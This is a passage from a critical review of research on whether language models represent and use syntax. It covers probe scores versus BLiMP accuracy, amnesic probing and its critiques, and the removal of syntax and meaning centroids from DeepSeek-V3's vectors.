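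A last analysis compared tree scores within each model. For each of the 67 sets, the researchers tested whether the probe did better on sentences from pairs the model got right than on sentences from pairs it got wrong. This was true of at least five models in only eight sets. The result agrees with the regressions, though the test has little power where a model gets nearly every pair right, because few wrong pairs remain.

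### How much the null result can support

The paper concludes that probing does not predict performance on targeted tests "at all", but 32 models are too few to support that claim. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope. At the upper end, a probe score 10 points higher would correspond to a BLiMP accuracy 3 points higher. The observed correlation is about 0.28. With 32 models, a test like this would detect a true correlation of nearly 0.5 about 80% of the time, and smaller ones less often.

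The models aren't independent data points either, since four are versions of GPT-2, four are versions of Pythia and five are Llama models. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the BLiMP scores differ too little for the head-word probe to predict anything from them. When scores are close together, even a real relationship produces a weak correlation.

Pooling the different architectures could hide a relationship too. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews BLiMP results from many studies and estimates that left-to-right models score about nine points lower than bidirectional ones, after controlling for the amount of training text. If the two kinds also differ in probe score for unrelated reasons, a positive slope within each kind could disappear when one line is fitted to both. Separate regressions would avoid this problem, but each would include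 very few models.

The test sentences add noise. They come from templates, so a thousand sentences may contain only a few distinct trees, and a probe that misses one recurring link loses points on every sentence that contains it. A model can also split the two sentences in a pair into different numbers of tokens, which skews the comparison of their probabilities. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses only pairs of equal length for this reason. All the sentences are in English. Agarwal and colleagues expect the same failure in other languages but have no evidence for it.

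Despite these objections, a behavioural test is still the better way to find out which of several open models handles English grammar best, because the attachment score predicts this poorly. The study doesn't show that models ignore their syntactic representations. All 32 might encode trees well enough for BLiMP and use them, but differ in accuracy because of vocabulary or sensitivity to distracting nouns. Comparing models can't rule this out, and the researchers didn't intervene on any representation.

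### Probes for grammaticality itself

No one seems to have repeated the 32-model study, but two papers from 2026 train probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a more direct target than the syntax tree.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to separate 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, the probe beat the models' own sentence probabilities, although its training data contained none of BLiMP's subtle errors. The rank correlation between probe scores and probabilities was only 0.23 to 0.31. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but differed in plausibility, the probabilities did better than the probe. That is good evidence that the probe had not simply learned which sentences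 are likely.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and classified new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test sentences from BLiMP. Comparing probabilities outperformed the probe by up to 13.4 points in the smallest models, but the probe did better by up to 6.9 points in the largest. Some phenomena were easier to detect with the probe in nearly all models, and others with probabilities.

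To rule out likelihood as the explanation, Li and Kim trained the probe on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly better than one trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 points. Successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English in the five strongest models.

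These results qualify the Stanford finding but don't overturn it. A probe aimed at grammaticality gets many BLiMP pairs right, so the vectors contain information relevant to the task. But if a probe beats the model's own probabilities, the vectors contain information that the model's output doesn't fully reflect. Li and Kim also say they have not linked their direction to any representation of sentence structure. Neither study altered a vector to see whether the model's choices would change.

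### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

An experimenter can test directly whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a procedure for this and applied it to BERT. If BERT needs a word's part of speech to predict the word, deleting part-of-speech information from its vectors should make the predictions worse.

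They removed the information by repeated projection. First, they trained a linear probe to predict the property, which gives a direction w in the vector space for each label. Then they deleted each vector's component along that direction:

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

This probe can no longer predict the property from x′, but a new one might, using other directions. So they trained another, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe was at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

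Deleting directions can hurt a model whatever they encode, so the researchers added two controls. First, they deleted the same number of random directions. Second, they gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels were enough to explain the loss. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer when the input includes the word that BERT has to predict. This makes the task easy, and accuracy was about 94% before any directions were deleted.

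| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
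| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A probe read phrase boundaries from the vectors with about 85% accuracy, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. This is the study's clearest case of information that can be decoded but is apparently unused at that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, but six properties are too few for that result to mean much.

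The result for dependency labels provides almost no evidence. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves at most 30. Removing random directions on that scale was enough to lower accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%.

The result for the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags is more convincing. In tests that hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Where the text had "and", "of" and "a", the altered model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT seems to need part-of-speech information mainly to recognise that a position calls for a function word.

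### When removal takes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) challenge the first step of the procedure in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe can rely on a second property even when the property it is trained to predict would give perfect accuracy on its own. Their proof covers classifiers trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. These classifiers can rely on the second property because using it can widen the margin.

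In an invented example, each of four sentences has a vector with two coordinates, voice and topic. Voice is positive for passives and negative for actives, and topic is +1 for news and −1 for recipes.

| Sentence | Vector before removal | Vector after one removal |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, news | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Passive, recipe | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Active, recipe | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Active, news | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

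The voice coordinate separates passives from actives perfectly, with a margin of 1. A boundary that weights voice and topic equally also separates them, with a larger margin of √2, so the classifier uses that one. Deleting its direction gives the last column. The deletion was meant to preserve topic, but it removes topic entirely from two sentences and leaves voice recoverable in the other two. A second round of removal would delete everything. Topic and voice are correlated only over the two sentences nearest the boundary, not over all four.

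Kumar, Tan and Sharma then tested the consequence for amnesic probing. They trained classifiers that could not depend on a given property, because that property had the same value throughout their training data. For a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, the property was the presence of negation words. Removing negation by repeated projection should not have harmed this classifier, but it ended up guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data the probes learned from. An experimenter using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had relied on negation words. Stopping the removal early did not help in an artificial dataset, where it left a classifier that depended more on the unwanted property than before.

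Neither of the original controls fully answers this objection. Random directions rarely carry anything the model needs, so removing a useful correlated property will hurt performance more than removing random directions. Restoring the labels can help a retrained prediction step compensate for losses unrelated to the property, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also prove that adversarial training, which DSS-VAE uses to keep words out of its syntax variable, can fail in a similar way. An encoder that keeps the forbidden property can leave the adversary with exactly the same accuracy as one that has dropped it.

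### Removing fewer directions

In the main reply, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiments for three of the properties with two less destructive methods. For each label, mean projection takes the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average of all other words, and deletes that direction once. LEACE is a more elaborate projection that provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Both delete at most one direction per label, so at most 41 for dependency labels, where repeated projection deleted 779.

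The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal. The scores in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions. The unaltered model scored 94.1.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

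With repeated projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the original method provides no evidence that the model uses the removed information in those cases. With the gentler methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in every case, but the effects were much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 85, so most of the original drop came from damage to the vectors. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with either gentler method, compared with 87% after repeated projection.

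This answers only part of the objection. In the four-sentence example, the average passive is (2, 0) and the average active is (−2, 0), so mean projection deletes voice and leaves topic intact. But if most passives came from news reports, the averages would also differ in topic, and mean projection would remove some of both. A guarantee about linear probes doesn't prevent this or cover information in a nonlinear form. Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose checking the method by running the removal on a classifier known not to use the property and confirming that nothing changes. For cleaner evidence, they recommend pairs of sentences edited to differ only in that property. For syntax, that means changing a sentence's form while keeping its content, which is difficult because form and meaning overlap.

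There is fairly good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words, and weaker evidence that it uses dependency labels. Other models may differ. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mycal Tucker and colleagues in which changing the information a probe had identified altered a model's behaviour in the predicted direction, but not consistently across models or probes.

### 337 articles on what language models know about syntax

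Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models, published up to July 2025, and recorded 3,074 individual results. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this success rate varied little between grammatical phenomena. Behavioural accuracy varied more. Median BLiMP scores were above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to or where words like "ever" may appear.

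Probing thus seems about equally successful on phenomena that models handle well and on those they handle badly. This fits the Stanford result and is based on far more studies. But the comparison is crude, because the review relies on each paper's own conclusion about whether probing worked and, as Graichen and colleagues note, researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

The contrast between pure syntax and phenomena that border on meaning is also less clear outside BLiMP. Across more than 1,500 other accuracy scores covering 113 languages, models were below average on negation and on the link between verbs and their arguments, as expected. But they were also below average on hierarchical structure, which is about as purely syntactic as phenomena get, and not measurably worse than average on pronoun reference. The BLiMP medians show the clearer pattern because materials differ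 greatly across the other studies, but the wider data are still some reason to doubt it.

Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. The review doesn't give the total behind this percentage, but the accompanying chart covers all types of method, so the total appears to be all 337 articles (making about 64 studies) and probably not the 140 classed as mechanistic, meaning those that examine a model's internal workings. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and 69% of the articles tested only English.

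*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, one of the newer intervention studies, examines the same kind of pair that caused trouble in the Stanford study. It multiplied the activations of several attention heads in Pythia 1B by a constant and measured BLiMP accuracy again. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement improved, and all of the gain came from sentences where a phrase or clause with a distracting noun separates the subject from its verb. The experiment covers one small model, but it shows that changing the representation changes grammatical choices, which a correlation between probe scores and accuracy can't show.

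## Removing syntax and meaning from the sentence vectors of DeepSeek-V3

Elazar and colleagues removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's vectors. Acevedo and colleagues tried to remove all of a sentence's syntax, or all of its meaning, and then tested the vectors for both. Their main model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters. Its designers did nothing to separate syntax from meaning, so any separation must have developed during ordinary training.

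### The sentences and their partners

Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 250 part-of-speech sequences for English statements of six to ten words, then wrote sentences to fit each one. The researchers dropped sequences whose sentences sounded unnatural and sequences with fewer than five sentences. That left 2,098 sentences in 96 sequences, or about 22 per sequence. Each sentence then received three kinds of partner. These are some of the partners of "We must carefully observe the rules":

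| Partner | Example | Shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twins | We can barely see the stars | Part-of-speech sequence |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care | Meaning |
| Translations into six languages | Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten | Meaning |

Gemini and ChatGPT wrote a twin for each sentence. They were told to avoid the original's meaning and words, and each sentence shares only about 10% of its words with its twin. ChatGPT also wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any with a word overlap of 0.65 or more. The translations are in Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. For each language, a fluent speaker checked at least 50 randomly chosen translations, and the researchers repeated the process until every translation in the sample was acceptable.

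DeepSeek-V3 computes a vector for every token (a word or part of one) at every layer. To get one vector per sentence, the researchers either joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end or averaged them. Joining preserves word order, which averaging mostly loses.

### Subtracting the projection on an average

The syntax centroid S is the average vector of the twins that share a sentence's part-of-speech sequence. The twins have different meanings, which should roughly cancel out in the average and leave what the form contributes. The meaning centroid T is the average vector of the six translations, whose words and word order differ. To remove syntax from a sentence vector X, the researchers computed

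X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

and used the same formula with T to remove meaning. This is the projection from amnesic probing, but each sentence loses only one direction, which depends on its own part-of-speech sequence or its own translations.

Suppose the twins have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), so their syntax centroid is S = (2, 2), and the sentence has the vector X = (5, 1). Then X·S = 12 and |S|² = 8, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 2) from X and leaves (2, −2), which is perpendicular to S. The squared length falls from 26 to 8, so the syntax centroid accounted for 69% of the squared length of X.

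Subtracting S itself would give (3, −1), which still has a component along S. Subtraction can also create similarity that wasn't there. In the early layers, an English sentence's vector has almost nothing in common with that of its Spanish translation. Subtracting the Spanish vector from both the English sentence and its paraphrase therefore added the same new component to both, which made them much more similar.

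The syntax centroid for an original comes only from twins, and the one for a twin comes only from originals. Otherwise the formula would subtract a little of the neighbours' vectors from each sentence's vector, and a later comparison of neighbours would exaggerate the effect.

The averaging idea comes from Caucheteux, Gramfort and King's *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (2021), which used it with GPT-2 to look for brain regions that respond to syntax. For each sentence in stories that 345 people had heard in a brain scanner, they generated ten others by replacing each word with one of the same part of speech and grammatical role. They then averaged their vectors from layer 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers. This matching was stricter than matching part-of-speech sequences alone, because they also compared syntax trees and kept the sentences whose trees were most similar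 to the original's.

Caucheteux and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict part of speech and tree depth from their average, but not a word's frequency, word vector or semantic category, all of which could be predicted from the full GPT-2 vectors. Acevedo and colleagues report no equivalent check of their centroids. Some of their syntax centroids also average only five sentences, whereas Caucheteux and colleagues found that their own average needed at least eight to become stable.

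The newer study defines meaning better. Caucheteux and colleagues defined it as whatever remains after removing syntax, so it includes emotional tone and style, as they acknowledge. The newer study instead uses translations to define meaning directly, which allows part of the vector to be neither syntax nor meaning.

### Similarity by neighbour rank

The researchers did not measure how close a sentence is to its twin. They measured whether the originals and the twins have the same neighbours. Give each twin the number of its original. For sentence 17, find the closest other original, say number 305. Then rank all the twins by their distance from twin 17 and look up the rank of twin 305. Doing this for all N sentences gives an average rank R₁, and starting from the twins gives R₂. The similarity is

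1 − (R₁ + R₂) / N

If the nearest neighbours always coincide, both average ranks are 1 and the similarity is almost exactly 1. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the similarity is about 0. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 300 in both directions gives 0.7, and 600 gives 0.4. The same calculation works for originals and paraphrases.

Ranks are a sensible choice for long vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several popular similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the number of coordinates. By contrast, the chance level of a neighbour-based measure depends only on the number of neighbours and sentences. Acevedo and colleagues confirmed that randomly paired sentences score about 0 at every layer.

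However, a similarity of 0 is the wrong baseline for a test of syntax, because sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence also have the same number of words. Suppose a vector recorded only sentence length, and the five lengths from six to ten words were equally common. A sentence's nearest neighbour would then be a random sentence of the same length. The neighbour's twin would fall in the closest fifth of the twins, at a rank of about N/10 on average, so the similarity would be 0.8. A high score on this test could therefore come from length alone. Caucheteux and colleagues did control for length. Their unrelated sentences of matching length predicted brain activity less well than the syntax averages.

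### Syntax and meaning at different layers

With joined tokens, the syntax similarity is above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, and with averaged tokens it is above 0.4. By the calculation above, neither figure proves that the vectors contain more than length. Paraphrase similarity, by contrast, is low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and drops clearly only at the last layer. Averaging the tokens raises it, probably because paraphrases put the same content in a different order.

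The central peak is not limited to short, machine-written sentences. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) had already used a one-directional version of the same measure to compare DeepSeek-V3's vectors for sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels with those for their translations. The match was also closest in the central layers for all six language pairs they tested.

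Similarly, the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the syntax centroids is larger than the share along the meaning centroids in the first layers and smaller in the central ones. In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, the syntax share peaked very early, at up to about half, while the meaning share grew later. Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly the same results as DeepSeek-V3, except that Gemma's paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

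Removing the syntax centroid lowered syntax similarity considerably, and removing the meaning centroid did the same to paraphrase similarity, mainly in the central layers. As a control, the researchers removed mismatched centroids, which belong to another part-of-speech sequence or another sentence. This usually lowered similarity less, but with joined tokens it also had a strong effect on syntax similarity in the middle layers. The paper does not explain this exception.

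In the crossed tests, removing meaning hardly changed syntax similarity, and mismatched meaning centroids had a comparable effect. This test is one-sided because each twin lost the meaning centroid of its original, which is unrelated to the twin's own meaning. Removing syntax lowered paraphrase similarity significantly, again mostly in the central layers, and mismatched syntax centroids lowered it less. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

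### Two probes, before and after removal

To measure syntax, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the twins to predict a sentence's part-of-speech sequence, then tested it on the originals. There are 96 sequences, so guessing would score about 0.01. To measure meaning, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to an original and counted how often the right one was in the top three, where guessing would score less than 0.01. The table gives each score at the layer where it was highest.

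| Centroid removed | DeepSeek-V3, sequence | DeepSeek-V3, paraphrase | Qwen2 7B, sequence | Qwen2 7B, paraphrase | Gemma 3 12B, sequence | Gemma 3 12B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Mismatched meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
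| Mismatched syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The accuracy of 0.85 is better evidence of syntax than the similarity curves. A classifier that knew only a sentence's length would still have to choose among roughly 19 sequences and would get about 5% right. These are the changes for DeepSeek-V3, arranged as a two-by-two table, with each loss also given as a share of the distance to guessing:

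| Centroid removed | Change on the syntax test | Change on the meaning test |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | −0.75 (89% lost) | +0.05 |
| Meaning | 0.00 | −0.19 (22% lost) |

Each removal harms only the factor it targets, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. This happens in all three models, but the four numbers are less comparable than they look.

The loss of 0.75 partly results from the experiment's design. The centroid that the researchers subtract from a test sentence is the average of the classifier's own training examples for that part-of-speech sequence. After this removal, a simpler classifier that picks the centroid with the largest dot product would be wrong nearly every time, however much other evidence of form the vector still held. The dot product with the correct centroid would be exactly 0, and at least one of the other 95 would almost certainly be positive. The actual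 classifier was a logistic regression, which need not fail so completely, but it probably relied on much the same directions.

Training a new probe after the removal, as in amnesic probing, would not solve the problem, because the subtracted direction depends on the right answer and a flexible probe could identify the sequence from the missing component.

The loss of 0.19 has no such problem, since the meaning centroid comes from translations and the candidates are English paraphrases. Without its meaning centroid, a sentence's paraphrase still ranks among the top three of about 2,000 candidates in 66% of cases, so most of the information that identifies the sentence lies elsewhere in the vector.

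The two tests also use different vectors. The syntax classifier takes the vectors of the last three tokens joined end to end, while the paraphrase test takes their average. The meaning centroid accounts for more of the averaged vector, and the syntax centroid for more of the joined one. Each check that removing one property leaves the other intact therefore uses the kind of vector in which the removed centroid accounts for less. This biases the results towards a clean separation. Running both tests on both kinds of vector would correct the bias.

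### Paraphrase similarity falls, but paraphrase recall rises

Removing syntax makes paraphrases less similar by neighbour rank, but it raises the paraphrase test score from 0.85 to 0.90. With roughly 2,000 sentences, sampling error alone would rarely produce a rise that large. The score also rises in Gemma (0.55 to 0.64) and slightly in Qwen (0.91 to 0.92). The paper does not explain why the two measures disagree.

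The two measures can diverge because the paraphrase test compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, while neighbour rank depends on the relations among different sentences. In an idealised case, every original is the sum of a group component, shared by all sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, and an individual component perpendicular to all the others. Its paraphrase has the same individual component, plus a group component shared by the paraphrases in that group. Before any removal, a sentence's nearest neighbour comes from its own group, and so does the neighbour's paraphrase, so the similarity is close to 1. Removing the group component from the originals leaves vectors that are all equally far apart. The nearest neighbour is then arbitrary and the similarity drops to about 0, but every sentence still matches its own paraphrase better than any other.

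The group component is more likely to be broad meaning than form. It could be form if ChatGPT rewrote similar sentences in similar ways, for instance by turning them into passives, but then paraphrases should already be similar in the early layers, where syntax is prominent, and they aren't. The sentences that share a sequence with "We must carefully observe the rules" include "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". In all of them, someone must, could or will do something to several people or things. Averaging over these sentences preserves that content along with the form, so subtracting the average removes both. The specific content that remains is enough to pick out the right paraphrase. It may even work better for this, because fewer sentences look alike. If so, the asymmetry between syntax and meaning is partly a result of how the researchers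 built the syntax centroid.

A difference in preprocessing may also contribute. For the probes, the researchers first subtracted the average sentence vector from every vector. They describe no such step for neighbour ranks, and they argue that shifting every vector by the same amount leaves their measure unchanged. That is true of ordinary distances, but they also rescaled every vector to length 1 before measuring, so the ranking depends only on angles, which a shift can change. For example, the vector (1, 0) points the same way as (2, 0) and is 45 degrees away from (1, 1). After adding (0, 10) to all three, the first vector is closer in angle to the third than to the second.

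A large common part could also explain why mismatched centroids did so much damage in the middle layers. Suppose the first coordinate is common to all sentences, the second marks one part-of-speech sequence, and the third marks another. A sentence with the first sequence has the vector (10, 1, 0), and the centroid of the other sequence is (10, 0, 1). Removing the projection on this centroid leaves about (0.1, 1, −1). The vector has lost most of the common part and gained a negative amount of a sequence the sentence never had, so the control adds noise. If the common part is subtracted first, the vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, so the removal changes nothing. This fits the probe table, where the researchers subtracted the average and mismatched centroids had little effect.

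Paraphrase similarity fell mostly in the central layers, but the recall of 0.90 comes from whichever layer performed best after the removal. If that layer is outside the affected range, the two results don't conflict.

Gröger and colleagues warn that taking the maximum over many layers inflates a score even when there is no real signal, and that the inflation grows with the number of layers. With 2,000 test sentences, random error can add only a point or two to a score of 0.85. The larger problem is that the best layer after a removal may be the one where the removal worked least well. This makes the test stricter for the claim that removing syntax destroys the syntax score, since no layer of DeepSeek-V3 scores above 0.10. But the test becomes very lenient for the claim that removing meaning leaves syntax intact, because a single layer at 0.85 is enough to support it, and that could be an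 early layer where the meaning centroid accounts for very little of the vector. The similarity curves make this less likely, because syntax similarity stayed high across the network after meaning was removed. Choosing one layer in advance and reporting all the scores for it would remove the doubt.

### Part-of-speech sequences, short sentences and no generated text

This study represents syntax as a sequence of part-of-speech tags, which does not always determine the tree, as the mango and plot sentences show. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every sequence by hand and found that nearly all the sentences with the same sequence had the same structure. This keeps different structures out of the same group, but the classifier still doesn't test for trees, because it can identify the sequence from each word's part of speech alone. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could read parts of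 speech even from a network with random weights. The right test would use sentences with the same tags but different trees, which the researchers tried to avoid.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Language models wrote all the sentences, the originals are all in English, and none has more than ten words. The two centroids together explain at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers, even after the global average is subtracted. The researchers attribute the rest partly to syntax and meaning that their linear method misses and partly to information that isn't strictly linguistic. 40% is a lot for one direction per sentence in a space with thousands of dimensions, but much of both factors could still lie elsewhere. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* replaces the averages with subspaces trained to hold one factor each. No one seems to have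 published a critical reply to the study or an independent replication.

Acevedo and colleagues also didn't generate text with the model after removing syntax or meaning from its vectors. Their results therefore show what can be read from the vectors and how the vectors are arranged, but not whether DeepSeek-V3 uses either centroid to produce text. The researchers expect centroids could steer a model towards or away from a particular structure or meaning, but they leave this for future work.

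In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe given only the direction of a word's vector identified the word's part of speech 81.6% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a probe given only the vector's length and 16.7% for guessing. Yet disturbing the length damaged the model's handling of syntax more than disturbing the direction did. The comparisons in the neighbour-rank and probe experiments on DeepSeek-V3 ignore the overall length of each sentence vector.

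## Learned subspaces for syntax and meaning

Acevedo and colleagues removed a different direction from each sentence vector. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla instead learn one linear map that applies to every sentence. The map multiplies a language model's sentence vector h by a square matrix Q and cuts the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_syntax, z_meaning, z_rest]

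Q is invertible, so z contains the same information as h. The question is whether some Q puts syntax mostly in the first block and meaning mostly in the second.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

The researchers compare three families of maps, each of which includes the one before it. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so it succeeds only if different neurons carry syntax and meaning. An orthogonal map can also rotate the space, so it can undo the 45-degree mixing that gives a disentanglement metric a score of zero. An invertible map can also stretch some directions more than others.

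Stretching helps when two factors lie along directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose v is a sentence's voice, t is its topic, and the model stores h = (v + t, t). Reordering the coordinates can't separate voice from topic because one coordinate always mixes them. Rotation can't either, because the only way to read voice without topic is h₁ − h₂, the only way to read topic without voice is h₂, and these two readouts aren't perpendicular. An invertible map can use both readouts, which gives z = (v, t).

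The condition number of a map is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for the map in this example. When the condition number is very high, splitting the coordinates into separate blocks means little, because the blocks can be nearly identical. For example, z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₁ + 0.001h₂ form an invertible map, but z₂ is almost a copy of z₁. Such a map can also magnify a trace of syntax a thousandfold, so that syntax dominates the block it falls in.

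Saha and colleagues therefore define their third family as maps with a bounded condition number. But the construction in their appendix only ensures that the stretches are above zero. In a check on an image model, some maps reached condition numbers around 10,000.

### Training on paraphrases and shared templates

The training data are 3,900 sentence pairs from a corpus of human-judged paraphrases. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a third sentence with the same grammatical template as the first but different words. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same template as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting".

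The language model stays frozen, and only Q changes. For a sentence x, the loss on the meaning block is

−log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x⁻)/τ) ]

Here x⁺ is the paraphrase, the x⁻ are other sentences, sim is the similarity of two sentences within that block, and τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest x⁻. The syntax block uses the same loss, with the same-template sentence as x⁺.

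The loss discourages content in the syntax block only indirectly. Two sentences with the same template differ in content, so any content in the block makes their representations less similar. A small trace of content barely raises the loss, so training can leave it in. Training therefore produces blocks in which distances between sentences reflect syntax or meaning, but a probe might still decode the other factor from them.

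### One right partner among 71 candidates

The test uses 627 sentences from a brain-imaging study. For each one, Gemini wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same template. The syntax test compares the original with one same-template sentence and the 70 paraphrases, and a block succeeds if the same-template sentence is nearest. The meaning test instead uses one paraphrase and the 70 same-template sentences, and the paraphrase must be nearest. Guessing would succeed in 1.4% of cases.

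This design is demanding in one respect, because every wrong candidate matches the original on the other factor. A block dominated by meaning would do worse than guessing on the syntax test, since it would rank all 70 paraphrases above the correct candidate.

The paper summarises each pair of accuracies with the ratio used for the four invented models at the start, (right − wrong) / right. It calls this ratio "selectivity", but "retrieval advantage" is clearer because "selectivity" already has another meaning for probes. The table gives the results when only the nearest candidate counts.

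| Model | Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | Invertible | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption labels them Pythia 410M, and the appendix, which lists all three models, confirms this.

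Permutations separate little or nothing, so syntax and meaning aren't in different neurons. Rotation accounts for most of the gain. Saha and colleagues say that invertible maps do best, and this holds on every measure for Pythia 160M and GPT-2 XL. For Pythia 410M, rotation matches or slightly beats them on some measures, but with a single data split and no error bars, nobody can tell whether such small differences are real.

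The ratio also hides how often the search succeeds. These accuracies are invented:

| | Right block | Wrong block | Retrieval advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same retrieval advantage, but in B the right block misses the partner about five times in six. In C, the right block finds the partner as often as in A, yet the retrieval advantage is much lower than in B. The paper's charts show the accuracies used to compute this ratio for the invertible maps, but not for the other two families.

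### Clues other than syntax and meaning

A syntax block that recorded only sentence length might often pick the right candidate. Gemini was prompted to write paraphrases of about 10 to 15 words, whatever the length of the original, while same-template sentences keep roughly the original length. The sentence about whales has nine words, so a paraphrase that followed the prompt would be longer.

Function words are another clue, since the whale and dolphin sentences share "through", "their" and "when". The paper reports that same-template sentences have almost no words in common, but its measure counts only identical tokens at identical positions. If a model splits "blowholes" into two tokens and "echoes" into one, the shared words that follow are one position apart and no longer count.

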